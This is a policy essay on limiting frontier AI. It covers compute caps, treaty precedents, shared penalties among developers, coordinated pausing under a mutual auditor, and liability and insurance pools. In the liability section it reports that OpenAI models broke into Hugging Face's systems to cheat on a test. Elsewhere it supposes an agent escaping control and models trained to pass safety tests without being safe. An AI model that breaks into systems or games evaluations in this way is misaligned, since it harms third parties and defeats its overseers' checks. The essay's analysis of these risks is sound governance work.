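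Better algorithms also weaken this limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 4.8-fold a year (1.58 × 3), almost as fast as raw compute has been growing without a limit. One reader suggested measuring the improvement on a basket of tests, as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods, and adjusting the limit accordingly.

This proposal is based on the 2°C goal in the Paris climate agreement, which gave governments, companies and campaigners a common number to work towards. The proposal sets a target rather than a cap, leaves open how to measure growth, and applies its yearly limits to each model separately.

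| Proposal | What it limits | Who is bound | How others check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Each training run, at 10^24 FLOP | States that sign, including their armies | Governments report their own hardware | Report to the Security Council, no fixed penalty |
| Scher and colleagues | Each training run, research and possibly chip output | States that sign, with pressure on the rest | Declared sites, inspectors and intelligence services | Sanctions, up to disrupting the project |
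| Wenger | Power of new data centres | The United States and China, with others invited | Satellites, chip accounts and inspections | Not specified |
| 0.2 orders of magnitude | Growth of training compute | Everyone, in principle | Not specified | Nothing |

The institute's draft is the most convincing of these on enforcement, but it is by far the hardest to get governments to accept. The institute's researchers concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. Wenger's limit is much easier to negotiate and check, but it would probably have to tighten every year as chips improve.

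### What China would do in the meantime

A ceiling on one bloc can push training elsewhere. Suppose a bloc cuts its training compute from 100 units to 80, and developers outside it respond by raising theirs from 20 to 25. That increase offsets a quarter of the cut, so the world's total falls by 15 units instead of 20.

AI chips are harder to move beyond a cap's reach than factories are, because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Their draft agreement would give countries a reason to join by barring non-members from buying AI chips. Taiwan's participation could be difficult because many governments don't recognise it as a state. But it already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without being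 a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it could do the same for its chip factories. Researchers and algorithms, however, can cross borders much more easily than lithography machines.

The usual objection to an American ceiling is that it would give China the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead suggests because much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American models stopped improving, there would be less to copy. On these estimates, if China took a year to close a six-month gap, it would be advancing about half as fast as it does with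 American help.

The group adds that American companies couldn't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. If they race ahead, China may steal the same capabilities soon afterwards. A slowdown that companies used to improve their security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous level of capability.

This answers the objection only if the halt is short. The group itself says that a purely domestic slowdown can gain a year at most, and that the United States would have to speed up again before China overtook it. Officials would need to know how close China was, which is difficult if a Chinese developer keeps its best model private. The year is also only an estimate, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that an American pause would gain about six months. They thought an agreement between the United States and China alone might last a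 couple of years before a developer in some third country caught up.

A wider agreement can last longer, but countries would keep building or holding chips that they weren't allowed to use for better models. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all of those chips to AI research at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had ever slowed down. In its *AI 2040* scenario, the AI Futures Project therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten both sides with the loss of their chips. The group also warns that without preparation, an international pause might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could yet verify a less drastic measure.

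The US and Chinese governments are a long way from any such arrangement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to compare methods for testing models before release. But at the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

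Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate and keep AI under human control, while Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they still disagreed over AI chips and export controls, and expected to meet again in December. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

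None of these agreements limits compute. The warning channel resembles the hotline in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, and Scher and colleagues would begin their own staged plan with steps that build confidence, but countries can exchange warnings for decades without accepting a ceiling.

### Tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals

Hostile blocs have accepted shared ceilings before. In November 1990, the 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each group to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. The members of each group divided its total among themselves and told the other side the result. No country could have more than about a third of the weapons allowed across both groups.

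Before the ceilings applied, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where they didn't count under the treaty. It also assigned some army equipment to its naval infantry and claimed that this was exempt, but backed down after other countries objected. A government facing a compute ceiling could similarly move chips to a country outside the treaty, or classify a data centre as military.

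The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty had entered into force, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. In May 1992, the successor states in the area the treaty covered met in Tashkent to divide the Soviet share. Of 13,150 tanks, Russia could keep 6,400, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800, and four smaller states took the rest. The treaty thus survived the breakup of its largest member, and by the end of 1995 the signatories had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Each side had sent inspectors to watch the other's reductions.

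The two groups, however, no longer matched any real alliance. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the ceiling of the old eastern group, so NATO could gain three armies without using any of its own allowance. The signatories agreed that year to replace the group ceilings with national ones, but NATO's members wouldn't ratify the change until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and left the treaty in 2023.

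An AI treaty with one ceiling for America's allies and another for China's would have the same weakness. Suppose the American group may use 60 units and the Chinese group 40. If a country with a share of 10 moves from the Chinese group to the American one, the American group controls 70 units while the treaty still records 60. Negotiators could prevent this by attaching every share to a country and stating in advance what happens when that country changes sides.

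### Europe's joint promise under Kyoto

Countries that expect to remain allies can share one ceiling and divide it among themselves. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the European Community and its fifteen members promised to keep their greenhouse gas emissions over 2008–2012 at 8% below the 1990 level. They divided this joint target very unevenly. Germany and Denmark had to cut by 21% and Britain by 12.5%. France could stay level, while Spain could emit 15% more, Greece 25% more and Portugal 27% more, because they were poorer and expected to grow. The carbon market then applied part of the limit to power plants and factories, and each government limited emissions from its own cars, homes and farms.

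Under the protocol, if the group met its joint target, every member counted as complying, including any that had missed its own share. If the group missed the target, each country was responsible for its own share, together with the Community.

A bloc of three countries might have a compute ceiling of 100 units, split into shares of 50, 30 and 20. If they use 45, 35 and 18, the total is 98 and nobody is in breach, even though the second country is 5 units over its share. If they use 50, 36 and 20, the total is 106 and the second country is responsible for the 6 extra units. Under Kyoto's rules, a country had to make up its excess in the next period, plus 30%, which here would be 7.8 units.

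The fifteen countries beat their target, with average emissions about 12% below the 1990 level. Some of this was luck, since East German industry had collapsed after reunification, Britain had switched from coal to gas for other reasons, and the financial crisis cut emissions everywhere. Austria, Italy and Spain emitted more than their shares and had to buy credits. The arrangement still shows that a bloc can accept one ceiling, divide it unequally and keep to it for five years.

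The Kyoto Protocol also stated that a change in a group's membership would not alter existing commitments. Ten more countries joined the European Union in 2004, and emissions in many of them had fallen steeply since 1990, but the original fifteen members couldn't count those reductions toward their target.

### The five tests between states

Governments can measure tanks, emissions and large data centres well enough to cap them. Small clusters of chips and new algorithms are much harder to measure, and a few years of improvements in algorithms can make small clusters capable enough to matter.

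Neither precedent had a stable membership. One of the two military groups dissolved, the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew from it. An AI treaty could do somewhat better as long as the world depends on a few chip suppliers, but it would lose that advantage if China learned to make enough advanced chips on its own.

The European Community had courts that could rule against its members, which made its internal division of the Kyoto cap much more credible than the protocol's own penalties. A country could escape Kyoto's 30% surcharge by refusing to take part in the next period. No court can compel the United States or China to obey an AI treaty, so the main sanction would be the threat that the other side would resume training. That threat works only while each side thinks it would be worse off in a race.

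The two sides agreed to ceilings on tanks despite their rivalry. Each mainly feared a surprise attack, and equal limits reduced that risk for both. The United States and China may come to see a loss of control over AI as a similar common danger, but Trump has so far put the American lead first. Kyoto is a weaker guide here because Spain and Germany were hardly rivals over emissions.

Compared with emissions and arms treaties, an AI treaty is weakest at undoing violations. A country can make up for excess emissions later, and inspectors can watch workers cut up a surplus tank. But a government that trained a forbidden model could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy. Chips are more like tanks because inspectors can verify their destruction, and the institute's draft counts even a broken chip as working until they have certified that it was destroyed.

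## What happens if every member is penalised for one member's breach?

When one developer takes a country over a treaty ceiling, the whole country is in breach. A regulator could similarly penalise every developer in a group when the group exceeds its cap or when one member breaks a safety rule. The aim would be for members to monitor one another. But depending on how the regulator divides the penalty, it can give each member very little reason to comply.

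### Why sharing a penalty weakens it

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed teams in which outsiders can see the joint result but not what each member contributed. Suppose four people can each do a job that takes effort they value at $60 and adds $100 to the team's earnings, which they split equally. If all four work, the team earns $400 and each member is $40 better off. But a member who doesn't work avoids $60 of effort and loses only a quarter of $100, or $25, so none of them works.

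Dividing the team's output unequally doesn't solve the problem. According to *Moral hazard in teams*, Border's lecture notes on Holmström's model, the crucial condition is that the members' shares must add up to what the team produces. A member does the right amount of work only if she receives all of each extra dollar she earns for the team. A team of four would have to pay its members four dollars in total for each extra dollar it earned, but their shares can add up to only one dollar.

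Fines work the same way. Suppose four developers each pay a quarter of a fine equal to the damage they cause together. A precaution that costs one developer $1 million and prevents $3 million of damage would save that developer only $750,000 in fines, so the developer wouldn't pay for it.

Someone outside the group can fix this, because the members' pay then no longer has to add up to the team's earnings. Suppose an outsider takes all the team's earnings whenever they fall below $400. A member who stays at home loses her entire $100, so she works. But if she expects a colleague to stay at home, she will get nothing either way and might as well stay at home too. The outsider also profits when the team fails, so it would be unwise to pay an AI auditor out of the fines.

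### A river with several farms

Fertiliser and soil wash off many farms into the same river. An inspector can measure the pollution in the water but can't easily tell which farm it came from, and the weather changes the amount. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every farm according to the total in the river. (A journal published the scheme in 1988.) Each farm pays

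t × (total − target) + k when the total is above the target

t × (total − target) when it is not

Here t is a charge per unit of pollution and k is a fixed penalty. When pollution is below the target, the payment is negative, so the farm receives money. The regulator can use t alone, k alone or both, and can set them differently for each farm.

Each farm pays for the full damage rather than a share of it. If an extra kilogram of pollution does $100 of damage, every farm pays $100. A farm that lets another 10 kilograms into the river pays $1,000, so its incentive to prevent the pollution matches the damage. If there are four farms, the other three also pay $1,000 each, and the government collects $4,000 for $1,000 of damage. Segerson, citing Holmström, points out that total environmental payments don't have to equal the damage.

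The fixed penalty, k, gives each farm a reason to lower the chance of missing the target. Suppose k is $50,000 and a strip of grass beside the river lowers that chance from 12% to 10%. The grass saves each farm $1,000 in penalties on average, so a farm would plant it if planting it cost less than that.

The regulator only has to monitor the river, and each farmer can choose the cheapest way to keep it clean. But a careful farmer may have to pay after heavy rain, and a careless one may receive money after a dry spell. The subsidies could also cost the government far more than the cleaner water is worth, because each farm is paid for the whole improvement. A fixed penalty alone avoids the subsidies, but it can't reward a farm that does more than its share. The regulator also needs to know what precautions cost and how each farm affects the river to set the charges correctly.

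### $5.5 billion for one or $21.8 billion for four

In the race for $100 billion, a fine on the cheat alone only had to exceed the $5.5 billion it gained by breaking the $40 billion cap, provided inspectors caught every breach. If all four developers split the fine equally, the cheat pays a quarter of it. The gain is $5.455 billion before rounding, so the fine must exceed

4 × $5.455 billion ≈ $21.8 billion

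If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the shared fine must exceed $43.6 billion to deter cheating. A larger group also needs a larger fine, because the cheat pays a smaller share of it. With five developers under the same $40 billion cap, a cheat would gain about $6.9 billion and pay a fifth of the fine, so the fine would have to exceed $34.3 billion even if inspectors caught every breach.

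Developers that obeyed the rules would pay about $16.4 billion of the $21.8 billion fine. The breach would already have cut each one's expected profit from $15 billion to $8.3 billion, and the fine would cut it further to $2.8 billion. Without any cap, each would have expected $6.25 billion, so a developer would accept this arrangement only if it had some trust in its rivals. On these numbers, the cap stops being worthwhile for a developer that puts the chance of a rival cheating above about 70%.

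A fixed fine has another weakness, which also kept Holmström's team from working. If the members expect one developer to cheat, they expect to pay their share of the fine whatever they do. A second developer can then gain about $2.7 billion by cheating too, without increasing its fine. If all four reason this way, they return to the uncapped race and also pay the fine.

Segerson's charge per unit avoids this, because each further dollar adds to the charge. When all four developers spend $10 billion each, an extra dollar raises a developer's expected winnings by $1.875, for a net gain of 87.5 cents. A charge of 87.5 cents on every developer, for each dollar the group spends above $40 billion, would cancel that gain. But if one developer overspent by $2 billion through an accounting mistake, each of the four would owe $1.75 billion, or $7 billion in total.

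Charging only the overspending developer the same amount would deter it just as well and cost the others nothing. A regulator therefore needs a joint penalty only when it can't tell who is responsible. Farm runoff is hard to trace to one farm, but compute can mostly be traced to one developer, since an auditor can log each developer's chip-hours separately. Incidents can be harder to trace. When Hugging Face caught the intruder in July, it didn't know at first whose models had broken in.

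A shared fine can also discourage developers from reporting one another's breaches. A developer that discovers a rival's breach would like the regulator to stop it, and reporting it costs nothing if only the rival is fined. Under the shared $21.8 billion fine, the developer that reports the breach must itself pay $5.5 billion. The regulator could exempt whoever reports first, but developers might then put more effort into finding one another's mistakes than into preventing their own.

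A regulator can use a joint charge more gently by holding it back as a threat. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied voluntary pollution control in which the regulator imposes a group charge only if the polluters fail to meet the goal on their own. Whether the polluters settle on the cheapest precautions depends partly on how the charge is designed and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively. The regulator can also threaten to cut subsidies. A government could similarly give developers a target for total compute and charge them all if they missed it.

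### Can groups meet a target without knowing who cheated?

Laboratory experiments suggest that group penalties can work, at least when they are well designed. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, John Spraggon tested four contracts of the kind Segerson had proposed. Some resembled Holmström's all-or-nothing contract, under which a group can settle into either good or bad behaviour, while others had only one stable outcome. Spraggon found that contracts could bring the group as a whole much closer to the desired result, whereas earlier experiments by Nalbantian and Schotter had suggested that groups needed costly monitoring or competition between teams.

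However, the group total doesn't show how efficiently the group met its target or how evenly the burden was shared. Spraggon then ran six sessions, reported in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, in which participants had different payoffs. The groups could still reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. In another experiment, Spraggon gave participants less information, which had no significant effect on the group total but made the outcome less efficient, as some people chose lower numbers or chose more randomly. Such results might satisfy a regulator that cared only about total compute, but probably not the developers, since some of them would give up much more than others to keep the group within its cap.

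Collusion could also undermine the scheme. Suppose four farms face the $100 charge and the matching subsidy. A farm that cuts its pollution by a kilogram on its own gains $100, but if all four agree to cut a kilogram each, every farm gains $400. They therefore have a reason to cut pollution far below the target at the government's expense. *Exploring the Performance of Ambient-Based Policy Instruments* (Poe, Schulze and colleagues, 2004) examines the case in which polluters can cooperate. Karp also considers small groups of polluters, which may act strategically towards one another and the regulator. A group of only four frontier developers might do the same.

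The subsidy would be especially unwise for AI. Developers already save money when they all hold back, so a regulator that also paid them for staying under the cap would be funding a cartel. A charge that applies only above the cap doesn't have this problem.

### Removing joint liability from small loans

The best field evidence on joint penalties comes from the Philippines, where the Green Bank of Caraga lends to women who run small businesses. A first loan was between 1,000 and 5,000 pesos (roughly $18 to $90). Each borrower belonged to a group of five within a larger lending centre. If she didn't repay, the other four were liable, and if they couldn't cover the debt, the whole centre was liable.

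*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes an experiment in which a bank removed joint liability from randomly chosen centres on the island of Leyte. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank switched 80 of the 169 centres to individual liability, while the other 89 kept joint liability. All the borrowers continued to make their payments at weekly group meetings.

The researchers followed the loans for almost three years and found no significant increase in default. Among existing borrowers, about 3% of loans still had something overdue 30 days after the final payment date. Individual liability raised this by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, but the standard error was just as large, so the true effect could easily be zero, and a doubling can't be ruled out either. On average, only 0.2% of the balance was overdue at the final date, and that share hardly changed.

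Individual liability helped the bank keep its customers. A centre converted to individual liability had nearly three more active accounts, compared with an average of about 15. Such centres were also 13.7 percentage points less likely to dissolve, according to J-PAL, a research centre that summarised the trials.

In a second trial, the bank expanded into new areas and assigned 43 villages to joint liability, 41 to individual liability, and 40 to joint liability for the first loan only. Repayment again didn't differ significantly, but the bank opened centres in only 68 of the 124 villages. Loan officers were reluctant to lend in some places without guarantors, so the trial provides weaker evidence about the riskiest villages.

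These results weaken the case for joint penalties. Borrowers with individual liability watched one another's loans less closely than those with joint liability, yet they repaid about as well. Giné and Karlan suggest that peer pressure may have been enough without the legal obligation. But the joint penalty removed in the trial may have been fairly mild. According to Giné and Karlan, loan officers enforced joint liability at their own discretion and often gave new loans to reliable borrowers while others in the group were in default.

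However, borrowers with weaker social ties were more likely to have repayment problems after the switch than similar borrowers who kept joint liability. Rival AI companies have much weaker ties than neighbours in a village, so a joint penalty might affect them more than it affected the average borrower.

Joint liability can also make a whole group fail at once, as when developers all cheat because they expect to pay the fine anyway. Giné and Karlan describe a case in which a fatwa forced Muslims to stop repaying their small loans. Borrowers then tended to default in groups with many Muslims, where those who wanted to repay would have had to cover the most debt. Members repaid either everything or nothing in 80% of groups, but this happened in only 20% of neighbourhoods, which suggests that joint liability was part of the cause.

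### One auditor and a pause for everyone

A joint penalty can cost developers time instead of money. The pausing scheme that Felstead examined under antitrust law works this way. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from GovAI, describe four versions of it, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In the version with a mutual auditor, the process runs as follows:

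1. Every developer signs a contract with the same auditor and lets it test all its frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research.
3. The auditor tells the other developers, and they do the same with their own similar models.
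4. The auditor investigates the failure while the developer secures the model and tries to make it safer.
5. Nobody resumes the paused work until the auditor gives permission.

Alaga and Schuett leave open which results count as a failure and which models count as similar. The answers determine how often developers pause and how many of them have to.

A developer that wants to avoid pauses needs both its own models and its rivals' to pass the tests, so it has a reason to put pressure on careless members. Alaga and Schuett expect this to encourage safety research and the sharing of results. The argument about sharing is convincing, because a company may lose less by giving its best safety method to a rival than by halting for six months when that rival fails.

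The effect on the careless developer is less clear. Suppose it is four months ahead of its nearest rival when its model fails, and repairs take six months. If it pauses alone, it ends up two months behind, whereas if everyone pauses, it stays four months ahead. A shared pause therefore punishes the careless developer less than a solitary pause would.

**A motive to hide failures.** For the same reason, the developer has less to lose by admitting a failure, but its rivals have more to lose from the admission, so they may not look very hard for failures. The mutual auditor helps because it runs the tests itself. Developers could still train a model to pass the tests without making it safe. Alaga and Schuett would make this harder by keeping the test questions private and some of the methods secret, and by using long evaluations that involve people at several stages.

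Developers could also show the auditor one model and release another. For example, outside evaluators tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. To prevent this, the chip supplier could check a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Any later update would change the fingerprint, so the auditor might have to test the model again.

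**Stopping a rival by failing.** Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and a laggard might do so to catch up. Suppose the leader earns $3 billion a month from its models and the laggard earns $100 million. If a pause takes similar models off the market for a month, the leader loses $3 billion and the laggard loses only $100 million. The laggard could also use the time to improve its algorithms.

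They reply that developers should run evaluations openly and protect whistleblowers. Several teams would probably have to take part in a fraud, and any of their members could expose it. That is a reasonable answer to faked test results, but a laggard could instead skimp on safety so that its model genuinely fails. Requiring the failing developer to resume work last would remove much of the temptation to do this. It would also restore some of the punishment that a shared pause removes, and with it some of the motive to hide a failure.

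A pause could cost developers that did nothing wrong millions or even billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett justify this as a precaution, because a dangerous capability found in one model may well appear in similar models. This justification holds only if the models are in fact similar. If a developer's model resembles the failed one only in size, pausing it protects nobody, and the developer loses money because of a rival's mistake.

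They also thought the worry that China would catch up during a pause was overblown, because they expected pauses to be short and, in 2023, believed that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The second reason looks weak now, given Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are only six to twelve months behind. The first still holds for a pause of a few weeks.

Alaga and Schuett called the mutual auditor close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, though they thought the law should eventually require such pauses. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could fill this role, ARC Evals, now METR. Developers have accepted more outside scrutiny since then, but they haven't publicly agreed to stop for one another. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 bound only OpenAI. Under the White House Accord each company hires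 its own auditor, which is closer to another arrangement in the 2023 paper, where every developer would pause if a model failed any auditor's test. The Accord doesn't contain that rule, and the auditors would have to agree on what counts as a failure before it could be adopted.

### Bad debts and dangerous models

Small loans pass most of the five tests. The bank knows who has missed a payment, existing members have to accept a newcomer into their group, and the bank can refuse the next loan. Two women in the same village may sell to the same customers, but neither gains a lasting advantage when the other defaults. A borrower can also repay a $90 debt late. Segerson's river example meets the tests fairly well too. An inspector can measure the total pollution, a farm can't move to another river, and the government collects the charge. Neighbouring farmers sell most of their crops in markets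 much larger than their valley, so they barely compete with each other.

Joint penalties suit AI much less well. Regulators don't need to punish the group when they can measure each developer's compute. They might need to for dangerous capabilities, but the tests for those are still unreliable. A developer outside the scheme can also keep working while the members pause, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett would therefore have members offer their frontier models only as an online service, not for download.

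A private auditor's sanction is also weak, because a developer could break its contract, pay the damages and carry on. The paper suggests setting a large penalty tied to the developer's revenue, or asking cloud companies to cut off computing power during a pause. A law would be stronger than either, but rivalry would still be a problem because each pause would help some developers more than others.

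The biggest difference is whether anyone can repair the harm. If a dangerous model escapes, fining four developers instead of one raises more money but doesn't get the model back. A shared pause is more promising because a failed test triggers it, ideally before the model has hurt anyone. But Alaga and Schuett accept that a model may already be too dangerous by the time it fails, and that provoking dangerous behaviour in a test is itself risky. The auditor can also wrongly fail a safe model, and the other developers can't recover the months they lose to the pause.

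## Who pays when one developer causes harm?

A fine goes to the government and a pause raises no money, so neither compensates the people an AI system has already hurt. If the developer responsible can't afford to compensate them in full, the liability rule determines whether its rivals, taxpayers or the victims themselves bear the rest of the loss.

### A $20 billion loss and a developer with $5 billion

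Suppose one of four developers loses control of an AI agent, which disrupts payment systems and causes $20 billion of damage. The developer can pay only $5 billion, including its insurance. (A real frontier developer could probably raise more, but a real catastrophe could also cost far more than $20 billion.)

Under a fault rule, the victims get nothing unless they prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If they prove it, they get the developer's $5 billion and bear the other $15 billion themselves. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victims still can't get more than the developer's $5 billion.

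Joint and several liability lets victims recover the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible. The other three developers would owe something only if they had contributed to the damage, or if a law made all four liable for one another's harms. Under such a law, the victims could collect the entire $20 billion from the richest developer, which would then have to recover what it could from the others. If the developer that caused the harm paid its $5 billion and the other three split the remaining $15 billion equally, each of them would also pay $5 billion.

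Courts have occasionally divided liability by market share when victims couldn't tell whose product had hurt them. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she didn't know which company had made the pills. If AI developers were held liable this way for $20 billion in damage, four developers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market would owe $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. The victims would recover everything if the smallest developer caused the damage, but would be $3 billion short if the largest caused it and could pay only $5 billion, provided no developer had to cover another's share.

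Members of an industry pool agree in advance, or are required by law, to each pay up to a fixed amount after an accident. Suppose the developer that caused the harm first pays its $5 billion, and the other three members then pay up to $4 billion each. The victims would receive up to $17 billion.

| Rule | Culprit pays | Other three pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, culprit was careful | $0 | $0 | $20 billion |
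| Fault, culprit was careless | $5 billion | $0 | $15 billion |
| Strict liability | $5 billion | $0 | $15 billion |
| Joint and several, with all four answerable | $5 billion | $15 billion | $0 |
| Market share, culprit has 10% | $2 billion | $18 billion | $0 |
| Market share, culprit has 40% | $5 billion | $12 billion | $3 billion |
| Pool | $5 billion | $12 billion | $3 billion |

The rules also affect how careful developers are. Suppose a $100 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of this accident. It would prevent $200 million of damage on average, so it is worth taking. But a developer that can lose only $5 billion would save just $50 million on average by taking it, and under market-share liability a developer with 10% of the market would save only $20 million. Under the pool, the developer would still save $50 million, but its three rivals would together save $120 million, so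 they would gain by insisting on the precaution, or even paying for it, if they knew about the danger.

### Whose fault is an escaped model?

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it may be to prove fault. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (July 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil explained that if a human employee had broken in to cheat on an OpenAI test, OpenAI would have been liable even if the company had hired and trained the employee carefully. An AI model is not legally an employee, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent. Weil doubts that relaxing the models' safeguards for a test was clearly unreasonable. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and nobody has established what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

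He would hold frontier developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who blast with explosives or keep wild animals. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would impose a narrower form of this liability. The developer would have to pay if an AI system did something for which a human would be liable, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or was negligent.

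In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) also favours strict liability and suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable. That could help victims when the host is a large cloud company and the user has no money. It would also give the host a reason to check what its customers are doing.

Joint liability gets more complicated when several companies' agents work together. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes one company's agent passing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. The harm may come from the combination of agents, which no human chose. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself, but it doesn't settle which of the three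 companies should pay. Srinivasan wants developers to keep records that let a court trace each agent's part, because without them victims may struggle to prove that any particular company contributed.

### The pool behind America's reactors

The US nuclear industry has had an accident pool for decades. The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957 and amended several times since, requires a reactor's owner to assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

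The owner first buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one that no longer operates. Together they would provide about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor, so the two layers can pay

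$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.1659 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

A $20 billion nuclear accident would therefore leave about $3.7 billion for Congress to deal with, and the Act doesn't say where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait, because owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate, collecting $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

The operator that caused the accident pays no more per reactor into this second layer than a careful operator a thousand miles away. It would also lose its plant, which is a serious deterrent, but the limit still protects it from the largest losses. Critics therefore call the Act a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports, while liability for a similar American accident at three reactors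 would be limited to $47.8 billion.

Nobody knows how well the pool would work after a disaster, because no American accident has exhausted the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, roughly half of the private insurance then available. The insurers paid quickly, including living expenses for families who had left their homes.

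### How operators came to inspect one another

In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how INPO changed the industry. The utilities had worked largely in isolation before the accident, but afterwards they realised that one badly run plant threatened them all, hence the book's title.

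Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, gives Price-Anderson the credit, because it made operators insure one another. This shared liability probably wasn't their main concern in 1979. An owner then owed the pool at most $5 million per reactor, and Three Mile Island hadn't triggered any of those payments. Operators had more to fear from the public and regulators, who might close every plant after a second accident.

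An INPO inspection team has about 20 people, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission's report (2011). A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection. The team spends two weeks at the plant and several more weeks preparing and writing up its findings. INPO inspects every site every two years, but shares the results only with the plant's managers and the industry's chief executives.

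Once a year the chief executives meet in private and hear every plant's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. The chief executive responsible for a 4 must explain it to the group on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. The insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves can see the grades and charges less for plants with better ones. It would also consider dropping an operator that left INPO.

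INPO also depends on a government regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on duty. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

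Over INPO's first three decades, emergency shutdowns became much rarer and the industry's collective radiation accident rate fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. The oil spill commission gives INPO part of the credit. That seems fair, but regulators also became stricter and operators gained experience, so the improvement doesn't show how much INPO achieved by itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an organisation funded by the plants can be impartial.

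### Chemical companies without an outside regulator

The chemical industry's reputation also suffered as a whole after a disaster at one company. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American trade association launched its own version of Responsible Care, a safety and environmental management programme. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel members that didn't follow the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so.

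King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members became cleaner. It used government records from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted chemical releases by toxicity. It compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what a facility of its size and industry would normally emit, so that a large paint factory would not look dirtier than a small soap factory merely because of its size or product.

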